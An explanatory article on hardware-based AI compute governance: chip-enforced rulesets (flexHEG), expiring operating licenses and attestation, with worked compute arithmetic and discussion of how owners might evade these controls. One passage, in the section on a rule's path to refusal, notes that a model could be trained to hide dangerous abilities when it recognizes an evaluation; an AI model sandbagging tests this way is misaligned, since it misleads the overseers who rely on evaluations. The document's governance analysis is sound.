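# Automatic compliance determinations in AI governance: chip-enforced rules, expiring licenses and cryptographic checks

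## What an automatic compliance determination is

In an automatic compliance determination, a mechanism applies a fixed test of whether someone has kept to a rule, and the result triggers a consequence without any further decision. For example, a parking barrier stays down until the driver has paid. In AI governance, the term covers a group of proposals to build the mechanism into the computer chips on which companies train and run AI models. The chip stops or slows down if a user exceeds a limit, a permission expires or a cryptographic check fails. The alternative is a discretionary finding, in which a person or body, such as an inspector, court or committee, weighs evidence and decides whether a party has complied.

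These proposals start from chips because chips are easier to control than the other inputs to an AI model. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy code and data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also point out that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Computing work can also be counted, and legislators have already set thresholds for it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it then places extra duties on the developer. But developers supply that number themselves, and Ansari's (2026) review of arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,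 found that none had an independent technical means of checking the figures companies report.

### Four steps

Any compliance determination has four steps. Somebody sets a rule, somebody or something observes the facts, the facts are judged against the rule, and a consequence follows.

An imaginary treaty forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the model passes a safety test during training. In the conventional version, the rule is written in the treaty, and the evidence is the developer's own report, perhaps supplemented by electricity records or an inspector's notes. A board meets to hear the developer, who argues that a tenth of the computing went into runs that crashed and should not count. The board then votes. If it votes against the developer, the member governments still have to choose a penalty, and they may choose none. This can take months, and at every point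 someone can dispute the evidence, accept an excuse or trade a vote for something else.

In the chip version, a signed file stores the number 10²⁶, and a counter rises as the chips work. A program compares the two and blocks the next operation if the counter reaches that number with no record of a passed safety test. Whoever wrote the counting program decided in advance, possibly without noticing, whether the crashed runs count toward the total, and there is no hearing on the question.

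People set the rule in both versions. The chip takes over some or all of the other three steps, which is possible only if someone has stated the test exactly. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose one of the most ambitious designs, the flexHEG, which seals an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that can inspect and block the chip's traffic. Even they accept that some claims, such as that a given model is "safe", may be too imprecise for a device to check, in which case a person has to go through the records.

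### Chips, clusters and a reference case

An AI chip is a processor built for the large-scale arithmetic of training and running AI models, and it usually sits in a data center. Nvidia's H100 is the example in much of this literature. A cluster is a set of these chips joined by fast links so that they can work on one job. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Speed is measured in FLOP per second.

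An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that produces or changes these weights. It typically starts with random weights, which the chips adjust repeatedly as they process data, until the model does its task better. A training run is one such computation, usually spread over many chips. Inference means running the finished model on an input, such as a user's question, to get an output. The same chips can do both training and inference, which complicates any rule aimed at only one of them.

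One imaginary cluster will serve for all the arithmetic that follows. It has 29,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is roughly two-fifths of an H100's advertised peak in 16-bit arithmetic. It works on a single training run for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

29,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

That total matches the threshold above which US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model to the federal government, until the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The figures are illustrative, and the largest published estimates of training compute are higher. O’Gara and colleagues mention frontier developers using more than 100,000 H100s. At the pace assumed here, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days.

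The reference cluster passes the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on about the tenth day. Each chip contributes only about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to the full run, and one chip working alone would need close to 8,000 years to finish it, so the counter on any single chip never comes near 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit on the whole run therefore requires adding up work across chips.

### Signatures, firmware and attestation

A limit stored on a chip does little if the owner can edit it. Public-key signatures, which use a pair of mathematically linked keys, provide most of the protection against such edits. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed the message since. Having the public key doesn't make it practical to forge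 a signature, so a manufacturer can put it in every chip it sells.

Firmware is the low-level program that starts and controls a chip. In the simpler designs, the firmware includes the code that applies the limit, so an owner who wanted to escape the limit would try to load different firmware. Secure boot defends against this by checking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time the chip starts and refusing to run firmware that fails the check. The owner might then try an old version that the manufacturer signed before the limit existed. Rollback protection blocks this with a stored version number that can only increase. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, cites Nvidia's public documentation as evidence that the H100 has both features.

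Attestation lets other people check what a chip is or does, but it does not itself block any use of the chip. The chip collects information about itself, such as which firmware it is running, and signs it with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a record of each chip's public key, so a remote regulator can confirm that the information came from a particular chip.

Related techniques are in commercial use. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorized applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The report also warns that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A chip owner trying to evade a treaty could be such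 an attacker.

### Three families of design

Designs differ in how many of the four steps they hand to the chip.

| | Rules enforced on the chip | Licenses that lapse | Checks that only report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Whoever may sign the chip's rules: its owner, a government or a group of states | A regulator, as conditions for holding a license | Legislators, treaty parties or a contract partner |
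| Who observes | The chip | The chip meters its own use; the regulator watches the user | The chip, which signs what it records |
| Who judges | The chip | The regulator judges the user; the chip checks only for a valid license | A person or body that receives the statement |
| What follows | The chip blocks the operation | The chip stops or slows when the license runs out | Whatever that person or body chooses |
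| Where a person still decides | When writing and updating the rules | At each renewal | On every finding and every penalty |

Rules on the chip fit the definition of an automatic determination most fully. Petrie and colleagues call the machine-readable set of these rules a ruleset. They expect it to be generally the same for every user, so that whoever controls it cannot easily single anyone out. The chip's owner or, at the other extreme, a quorum of states could have the power to change the ruleset, but between updates nobody decides anything about a particular user. An owner could also bind its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, with no way to back out early, and prove to a rival that it had done so.

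A rule of this kind can apply to connections between chips rather than to a count of operations. CNAS's later working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes chips that can exchange data at high speed with only a certain number of other chips. The aim is to keep exported chips from being combined into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, whatever the owner intends.

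Operating licenses automate only part of a compliance determination. An operating license is a signed permission, limited by time or by quantity of work, which O'Gara and colleagues liken to a temporary password. The chip checks only whether it holds a valid, unexpired license. A regulator judges whether the user has behaved well, perhaps relying on an audit, an inspection or a report of missing chips, and then signs the next license or declines to. Petrie and colleagues therefore class operating licenses as discretionary mechanisms. The shutdown itself is automatic, and it happens whether the regulator has refused to sign a new license or is merely late in signing it.

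Some checks only report what they find and leave the judgment and the consequence to people, so they are not automatic determinations under the definition above. They belong in the comparison because they use much of the same hardware and some governments may prefer them. In the simplest check, a server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server, which may be enough to show that it is not in a prohibited country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, also deals with location checks on exported chips. In a more demanding check, many chips would combine their records into a signed statement that a model took less than some number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. The chips would then compare the total with the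 limit as well as record the computation, but someone else would still decide how to respond.

The same division appears in agreements between states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, contrast two kinds. In the first, each state uses its chips to prove to the others that it is complying. If a state fails to prove this, the others can retaliate by other means, and would probably stop complying themselves. In the second, the chips enforce a common ruleset and accept a new one only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, sign it. A government can leave the first kind of agreement immediately, but to leave the second it would have to break the protection on its chips or start making chips without it.

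Proposals often combine the families. Petrie suggests that a regulator could ask for attestation that a chip has used up its earlier licenses before issuing more, because an owner might otherwise stockpile them. In that scheme, the chip reports to an official, who decides whether to sign, and the chip halts if no signature arrives. A design might also have a chip fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset when its license expires, so that small-scale work can continue. Whether such a scheme is "automatic" depends on which step is meant.

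### What exists so far

No AI agreement known to be in force in December 2026 uses an automatic determination. The United States and China announced a dialogue in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the Council of Europe's convention on AI relies on transparency and oversight requirements (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*).

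The hardware is unfinished too. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and put both on-chip metering of FLOP and hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated software-based location checks one step closer to use. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a simpler license needing only new firmware could reach existing chips within a year, though he conceded that it would remain open to physical attack. The two assessments are compatible, since Ansari's "requires R&D" rating concerns mechanisms built into the hardware, while Petrie's estimate assumes cooperation from the manufacturer, which alone can sign the firmware.

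## The case for rules enforced by the chip

The most developed argument for putting the same ruleset on every AI chip comes from James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple. Dalrymple came up with the original flexHEG concept. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds speculative research, commissioned the group's three-part report of April 2025. The boldest version of the argument appears in two documents from August 2024, a short memo and an interim report. By 2025 the group had given up parts of it.

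### Prevention in place of punishment

Most laws are enforced by punishing people after they break a rule. This works only if someone is still able to punish the violator and the violator minds being punished. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that an AI catastrophe could have such far-reaching consequences that any later penalty would be irrelevant. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) adds that a violation might leave nobody able to punish the violator. Some terrorist groups are indifferent to punishment, and powerful states can resist it. A chip that blocks the forbidden computation stops all of these actors, provided they need that chip.

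Prevention could also change the behavior of governments that would prefer to comply. If a government suspects that a rival can break an agreement in secret, it has a reason to race ahead itself. The memo therefore sets a very demanding standard, under which every major player should be confident that no player is technically able to break the rules on its own.

Conventional verification can't easily provide that confidence, because it requires somebody to look closely at a rival's AI work. A state that opens its data centers to inspectors may give away military secrets or help its competitors build better models. A neutral inspector could avoid this by reporting only whether the state had complied, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers trusted with full access. They want the chip to take the inspector's place. Because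 the chip would block violations itself, it wouldn't need to send reports, so its owner could keep it in a facility with no outside network connection and carry in occasional firmware updates by hand.

A uniform ruleset would make it hard to single out one company or country. It would also let sellers worry less about their customers, because a chip with built-in rules applies them to any buyer, while export controls depend on judging who a buyer is and what the buyer will do.

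The last argument is that chip-enforced rules would make it hard to leave an agreement quickly. A government that renounced a ruleset-based agreement would still have data centers full of chips that enforced the common rules. Even a state that could manufacture chips without the enforcement mechanism would have to leave gradually. Petrie and colleagues expect this to matter most to smaller states, which would otherwise have to rely on a stronger state's promises.

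This argument assumes that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology. Petrie and colleagues accept that major states are very unlikely to agree to a comprehensive scheme unless they come to believe that it could. Punishment is usually adequate for harms that a court can put right afterwards, and it is much easier to arrange, so the argument for prevention applies to the rare violation that nobody could undo.

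### Inside a flexHEG device

A flexHEG device has a sealed enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One enclosure could hold several AI chips. In one version, a fine mesh of electrical conductors runs through the walls, and sensors monitor its resistance, which changes if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the device is unplugged, and the device treats a dead battery as an attack.

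In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the later report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish two kinds of protective enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. This is enough if the chips only have to prove what they did in the past, because an owner who fears being caught will hesitate to open thousands of enclosures. A ruleset also has to hold against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, so it needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before the owner can remove the rules.

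The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer. In the strongest version of the design, it sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, a position that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. From there it can monitor and control the traffic without relying on the AI chip to report its own activity. A separate processor is also easier to trust. Manufacturers keep the designs of AI chips secret, but a small standard processor could have a public design, and inspectors from any country could check randomly chosen units against it. Suspicious states could also put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and have them vote.

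The guarantee processor could recompute only a random sample of the AI chip's results to check that the chip had performed the operations its user declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about as much computing power as one streaming multiprocessor, the block that does a chip's arithmetic. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 of these blocks, so the processor would have roughly half a percent of the chip's power.

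The devices also have to recognize one another, since a single chip in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, generates a random session key for its outgoing data, and sends them that key in encrypted form. It then encrypts everything it sends. Devices outside the group cannot read the data, and those inside it can detect any changes made in transit.

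Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of this encryption for an H100. The fast links between chips carry 9 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, encryption and authentication take about 75 simple operations per byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second:

(9 × 10¹¹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4 percent

Encrypting all the traffic on those links would use about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, although dedicated circuits could do the work instead. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent would be a significant burden for developers in typical conditions, and that the threshold would be 5 percent if regulations required the system.

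A flexHEG device can stop work in two ways, with very different consequences. In one, the guarantee processor checks an operation, finds that it would break a rule, and does not mark it as permitted. The AI chip executes only instructions marked as permitted, so the operation does not run. The chip is undamaged and can continue with permitted work.

If the sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit erases the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. Without that key, the device can no longer prove that it is genuine. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip, for example by setting thousands or millions of microscopic one-time switches spread across it, or by igniting a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

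None of these mechanisms exists yet at the level of security the argument requires. The memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but according to Ansari's April 2026 review, on-chip metering of FLOP still had none. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also think national governments can probably break into the best enclosures now available, but say they cannot estimate the cost per device.

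### One rule, from text to refusal

Suppose a group of states agrees on the rule "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP unless the model has passed an evaluation". An evaluation tests how a model behaves, such as whether it can help plan a cyberattack. A developer plans to train a model for 130 days on the reference cluster of 29,000 chips, using about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

First, someone has to turn the sentence into a program. The threshold is easy to encode, but the programmers also have to specify which computations count toward a run, which test the model must take and what score is a pass. The wording also leaves a gap, because training changes a model continually, and a model that passes the test at 10²⁶ FLOP will be slightly different after another week of training. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring evaluations at appropriate intervals, which would close the gap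 if the states agreed on the intervals. Once the program is ready, the approvers sign it and the devices install it.

The devices restart at the beginning of the run, which clears any results left over from earlier work. They then form their encrypted group and set their counts to zero. The interim report also describes a check at this stage. The developer could submit a full description of the planned computation, and the devices could block the run on the first day because the plan exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP and contains no evaluation. They would still have to monitor any run they allowed to confirm that it followed the plan.

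If the developer submits no plan, the devices count the computing during the run. Each device sends a receipt with its results, and the receiving device uses the receipts to work out how much computing went into the data it now holds. For more than three months, the developer notices nothing unusual except one or two firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest updates every three months, so at least one would be due before the run reached the limit, and that update could change the rule partway through.

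On the hundredth day, one of the AI chips receives an instruction to merge results from several others. Its guarantee processor adds the computation used to produce those results to the computation needed for the merge, and the total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The processor then checks for a signed record that the model has passed the evaluation. There is none, so it does not mark the instruction as permitted. The same happens on every other device that tries to take the run past the limit. Training stops, although nobody has accused the developer of anything and no official needs to know that it has stopped.

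The developer can now have the model tested inside the devices. The evaluator supplies the encrypted questions, the developer supplies the encrypted model, and the device releases only the result. This keeps the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from training it on the questions. Petrie and colleagues note that a prototype of such private evaluations already exists on commercial hardware. If the model passes, the device signs a statement that identifies the tested weights, and the guarantee processors let the merge go ahead. If it fails, the consequence depends on the rules the programmers wrote, which might require more tests or extra security measures before training can resume.

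A developer could try to avoid the test by moving the half-trained model to chips without guarantee processors. A companion rule would prevent this by letting large models leave a device only in encrypted form, readable by other flexHEG devices. Altered firmware would fail the signature check, and opening the enclosures would trigger the tamper response. The developer could also leave the rules in place and cheat on the test.

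The test is the weakest part of this rule. A developer might train its model to hide a dangerous ability whenever it recognizes an evaluation. Petrie and colleagues call making evaluations robust against this a very difficult open problem. The guarantee processor can confirm that the right model passed the right test, but it cannot verify that the score reflects what the model can do. A plain limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, with no exception for tested models, would avoid this problem but would also block harmless models.

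### Binding commitments

A single ruleset for everyone needs someone with the power to write it, and rival states may never agree on who that should be. Without an outside rule-maker, owners can still bind their own chips for a fixed term, such as a year, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. Some bank vaults have a similar time lock. Staff cannot open the door before the set hour, so robbers who know this have less reason to threaten them.

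Two rivals could exchange such commitments, but neither would want to go first. If company A bound all 29,000 of its chips for a year and company B then changed its mind, A would still be bound. It would be hard to program a device to enforce a promise like "I will commit if you do". Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns binding some of their chips at a time. A might bind 1,000 chips, then B binds 1,000, and so on. If B fails to respond to A's third batch, A has bound 3,000 chips and B has bound 2,000, but A's other 26,000 are still free.

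Another difficulty is that both companies could be free again on the same day, when the term ends. To avoid this, each could promise to renew some time before its current commitment expires. If renewal were due three months early and B missed the date, A would have three months' warning while B's chips were still bound.

Binding commitments keep the main advantage of prevention, because a company that has bound its chips cannot break the rules halfway through the year, and its rivals do not have to rely on its good intentions. The owner also chooses the rules, so no outside authority gains power over its chips. But the method binds only volunteers. The argument for compulsory rules was meant to cover actors such as terrorist groups, which would never sign up, and states that expect to win a race, which might not.

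### What the authors now doubt

Dalrymple's original vision went further than the design described above. The devices would enforce an agreed ruleset by themselves, with bug-free software and unbreakable enclosures. They would never have to send information to an authority, and the memo claimed that they would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. The ruleset would also limit what future rulesets could contain, so that a later group of governments could not use the chips for surveillance.

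Eight months later, in the first part of the April 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues judged key aspects of this vision likely to be technically and politically infeasible, at least in early versions. Much of the difficulty is in stating the rules. A device can compare a FLOP total with a limit, but it can't check for malicious intent, because intent is not a property of a computation. In their example, a model searches a computer system for vulnerabilities, and the device cannot determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are also too vague for a device to check, especially when the developer is trying to fool it.

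Even when a rule is well defined, the regulator still has to write a program that applies it. Petrie and colleagues had already conceded in the interim report that this program would have to be able to judge any future workload. If a laboratory invents a new training method a year after the rules take effect, the program might misread the method and block it, or fail to recognize it as training and let it through. When chips only report, the laboratory can arrange its work so that compliance is easy to prove, but when chips enforce the rules, the regulator has to anticipate new methods in advance.

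Petrie and Aarne also mention Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can correctly predict how every program will behave. They are unsure how much this limit matters for AI training. A device that records each operation as it happens avoids the problem because it does not have to predict anything.

These difficulties undermine the promise of privacy. If a device cannot check what governments care about, someone has to see at least some of its records. Since no enclosure or program should be fully trusted until it has been widely used, Petrie and colleagues think early versions would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors have to know where the devices are and who owns them, which again requires a registry. Aarne and Petrie envisage an international body that tracks chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centers, while national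 intelligence agencies search for attempts at evasion.

Limiting future rules turned out to be just as hard. Suppose the original ruleset forbade any update that made a chip report to a government. A later update might instead require a license, which the government could refuse to issue until the owner sent in a report. To prevent such workarounds, the designers would need a formal language that could define "reporting" precisely and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change. Any flaw in that layer would also be permanent. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people with the power to set the rules would choose to limit that power.

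They mostly gave up the privacy and self-sufficiency of the original vision. The basic argument for prevention still holds for rules about things the devices can measure, such as how much computing went into a model, how many chips work together or where the model's weights are sent. Those rules would still require inspectors, but their job would be narrower. Checking that enclosures are intact and that factories build the agreed design reveals much less to a rival than reading the records of a training run.

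Uniformity also remains, because it depends on who must sign the rules, not on what the chip can observe. But it doesn't protect users from a bad rule that applies to everyone. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the use of the devices at very little cost. The rules would still bind a group indifferent to punishment on any flexHEG chip it could not break into. Petrie and colleagues expect some computing power to remain outside the system, so ordinary intelligence work would have to deal with it.

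Their conclusion about the original vision is more modest than the 2024 documents. In that vision, no chip forces its owner to report to anyone. They now think the best way to keep its spirit would be to use the devices for proving claims, and perhaps for binding commitments, with no mechanism for forced updates. But owners could then refuse new rules by refusing updates, so states that wanted to bind unwilling actors would have to accept forced updates and the risk that a future one would take away the owners' privacy.

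## The case for licenses that expire unless renewed

Operating licenses let a government stop chips even if no one has written a program that can recognize a dangerous computation, because the people who sign the licenses make the difficult judgments. Petrie worked out a detailed design in 2024, the same year he co-wrote the first flexHEG reports. Advocates of a worldwide pause in frontier AI training and a member of the US Congress have since taken up the idea.

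### Why not a stop command?

A licensed chip stops working when its license expires, unless it receives a new one. The owner can't keep it running by unplugging the network cable, because the current license still expires and nobody can sign a new one without the regulator's private key. A government could instead require every chip to shut down when it receives a command, but the owner could then unplug the cable so that the command never arrived and the chip kept working.

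Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that licensing can also work on air-gapped chips, which have no link to an outside network. An employee can send the request from another computer and carry the signed file into the data center. Petrie expects owners to prefer this to a system that lets a regulator monitor and control their chips remotely.

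Expiring licenses would also reduce the immediate damage from a stolen key. A thief with the key for stop commands could shut down a rival's data centers at once, whereas a thief with a licensing key could only keep chips running after they should have stopped.

The main drawback is delay, because a refusal takes effect only when the current license runs out.

Expiring licenses are most clearly useful against smuggling. A stolen chip would work only until its license expired, and a smuggler would have to deceive the regulator to get a new one. If inspectors found 500 chips missing from a data center, the regulator could stop signing licenses for those chips without knowing where they were or what anyone was doing with them. Petrie also suggests that regulators could delay licenses more broadly if a new model turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. A fixed ruleset would help then only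 if its writers had foreseen the danger.

### Petrie's firmware design

The owner first collects the device ID of each chip, a unique number that should be very hard to alter, and sends the list to the regulator, which can be done by email. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.

If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's device ID, a license ID and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second:

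10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks for a license and makes four checks:

1. The device ID matches the chip, so an owner can't use one license on thousands of chips.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number. A negative one would fail.
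4. The signature matches the regulator's public key. The manufacturer puts this key inside the firmware, so an owner who replaced it would invalidate the manufacturer's own signature.

If no license passes, the chip returns an error message and does not compute. If one passes, the chip records the license ID and adds the license's allowance to a meter, which counts down while the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. Owners can load several in advance to avoid interruptions.

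The record of used licenses is hard to protect. If the chip kept it in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory before using a license and restore the copy afterwards, and the chip would accept the same license again. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old copy would also carry a valid signature. Petrie prefers the kind of memory that rollback protection uses, made of switches that the chip can set but never reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare.

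Alternatively, the chip could generate a request containing a random number each time it starts, and the regulator would sign that request. An old reply would not match the new number, so the chip would need no record of past licenses. But the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

Restarts are a problem in the main design as well. The chip loses whatever remains on its meter when it powers off, because the meter reading is not stored in protected memory. If a chip with a 30-day allowance lost power on the second day, its owner would need another license to continue.

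Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. He did not need a finer measure because he only wanted to switch chips on or off.

### What the design requires and what exists

Petrie ranks the necessary security features by importance.

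| Feature | What it does | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keeps the owner from loading altered firmware, or an old version without the licensing code | High |
| Protected memory that keeps its contents without power | Stores the device ID and the record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every start |
| Attestation of the firmware version and license use | Shows the regulator that the owner has installed the update and is not stockpiling licenses | Medium |
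| Several usage meters | Make a false count harder to produce | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or a tamper response | Reveals a physical attack to inspectors, or destroys the chip during one | Medium |

The H100's rollback protection requires some protected memory, so Petrie infers that the chip has every feature he ranks as high. Nvidia's documentation doesn't establish how much of that memory is free for license records.

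Petrie roughly estimates that the firmware would take three months to develop as a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version. In the best case, new chips and chips already sold could have it within a year. He thinks it would probably be simpler to develop than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because it would not have to distinguish one kind of computation from another. But he had no access to the private details of chip architecture that would allow a better estimate.

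The estimate also depends on owners installing the update. Petrie suggests that governments compel them if the law allows. Otherwise, the update could be a condition of keeping a warranty or of favorable treatment when buying more chips. These incentives would work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty.

More than two years later, the progress Nvidia has announced is in tracking chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software verifies which chips a data center has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the company says the software covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes what appears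 to be the same software before its release, when it was planned as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

A licensing regulator would need much the same ability to identify chips and link them to an owner, so the tool makes that part of Petrie's proposal more credible. It does not test the license itself, because the announced functions give information to Nvidia's customers and government auditors, who then decide what to do. As of Ansari's April 2026 review, hardware off-switches still had no working prototype.

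### CNAS's version and the commercial precedents

CNAS proposes putting the license check in a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current license.

The firmware requirement addresses a weakness in Petrie's design. If a manufacturer releases firmware with a flaw, an owner can exploit the flaw indefinitely by never installing the correction. Under CNAS's proposal, the chip wouldn't run if its owner refused the correction. But this forces owners to accept updates, which carries the same risk of unwelcome new rules as on a flexHEG device.

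CNAS would use licenses mainly against owners who acquired chips in violation of export controls or refused a legally required check. It recommends introducing them in stages. The first stage would put an early firmware version on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling and tie the operating license to the terms of the export license. Later chips would be tamper-evident and then fully tamper-proof, reducing the need for inspections. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

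Manufacturers might cooperate in return for access to more customers. CNAS suggests the Commerce Department promise to relax some export restrictions for firms that build in the required features. Petrie expects licensing could let firms sell to buyers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

CNAS compares its scheme to the product licenses that unlock commercial software and reports that some businesses already use operating licenses for hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a related product, which activates features of Xeon server processors through firmware. CNAS also mentions multiplayer games that use a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in many computers, to prevent cheating.

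These products are good evidence that a function can depend on a digital permission, but not that the permission would withstand the well-resourced attackers CNAS warns about. A government that defeated an operating license could gain a cluster for training frontier models, which is a bigger reward than the free feature someone gets by defeating a product license.

### Limits by time or by FLOP

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to use licenses as part of a "Compute Pause Button", an international system that could temporarily halt AI training above a set amount of computing. Most of them are independent researchers, and one is from PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. Their plan also includes a chip registry, checks on cloud customers, and limits on chip exports and production. They do not assume governments are ready to adopt it.

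Normally, the system could approve renewals automatically. The authority could refuse a license if a chip had moved to a prohibited country or its owner had links to a banned organization. To begin a pause, it would withhold licenses more widely.

The group allows for licenses limited by time as well as by a FLOP budget. It cites Petrie's paper for firmware that counts FLOP, but his design counts clock cycles. The unit affects what an owner can do with a license.

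A license with an expiry date runs out even if the chip sits idle, so there is little point in saving it. But the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot set back. A license for a set number of clock cycles avoids this problem, since the chip only has to count them. However, this kind of license never expires if unused, which is why Petrie worries about stockpiling.

Developers could also stockpile a FLOP budget, but it uses the same unit as the legal thresholds. A regulator could license the reference cluster for 10²⁵ FLOP at a time by giving each of its 29,000 chips about 3.4 × 10²⁰. At full speed, the budget would last ten days. The developer would have to renew it nine times to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator could ask for a safety test or a progress report each time.

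This would be harder to build, because the chip would have to count arithmetic operations accurately. The budget also applies to each chip separately, so an owner with 290,000 chips and the same budget per chip could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the first ten days without any renewals. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers could evade FLOP limits on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set budgets based on an owner's total number of chips and watch for owners who pooled theirs.

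Both kinds of license are imprecise tools for pausing training because neither distinguishes training from inference. A regulator that withheld every license to stop a few training runs would also shut down the chips that answer customers' questions. With a FLOP budget, the regulator could instead cut the allowance by, say, 90 percent. With time-limited licenses, it could approximate that cut by renewing the licenses for only a tenth of an owner's chips. In both cases, the owner would choose how to use the remaining capacity and might give all of it to training.

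### How much an owner can do after a refusal

Suppose the reference cluster receives a 30-day license and the regulator decides a day later not to renew it. The owner still has 29 days, or about 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds:

29,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is also enough to finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run if the developer has already completed 71 of the 100 days.

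Shorter terms leave less time for a chip to keep running after renewals stop, but they require more renewals. They also use up the chip's protected memory faster. The last column below assumes that the chip has 100 spare one-time switches and sets one for each license.

| License term | FLOP still possible if refusal comes after one day | Licenses per chip per year | Time until the switches run out |
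|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 50 years |
| 30 days | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 12 | 8 years |
| 7 days | 6 × 10²⁴ | 52 | 23 months |
| 1 day | 0 | 365 | 100 days |

With a half-year term, the owner could complete the 100-day run after the refusal and still have 81 days left. To keep the computation possible after a refusal below 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator would need a term of ten days or less.

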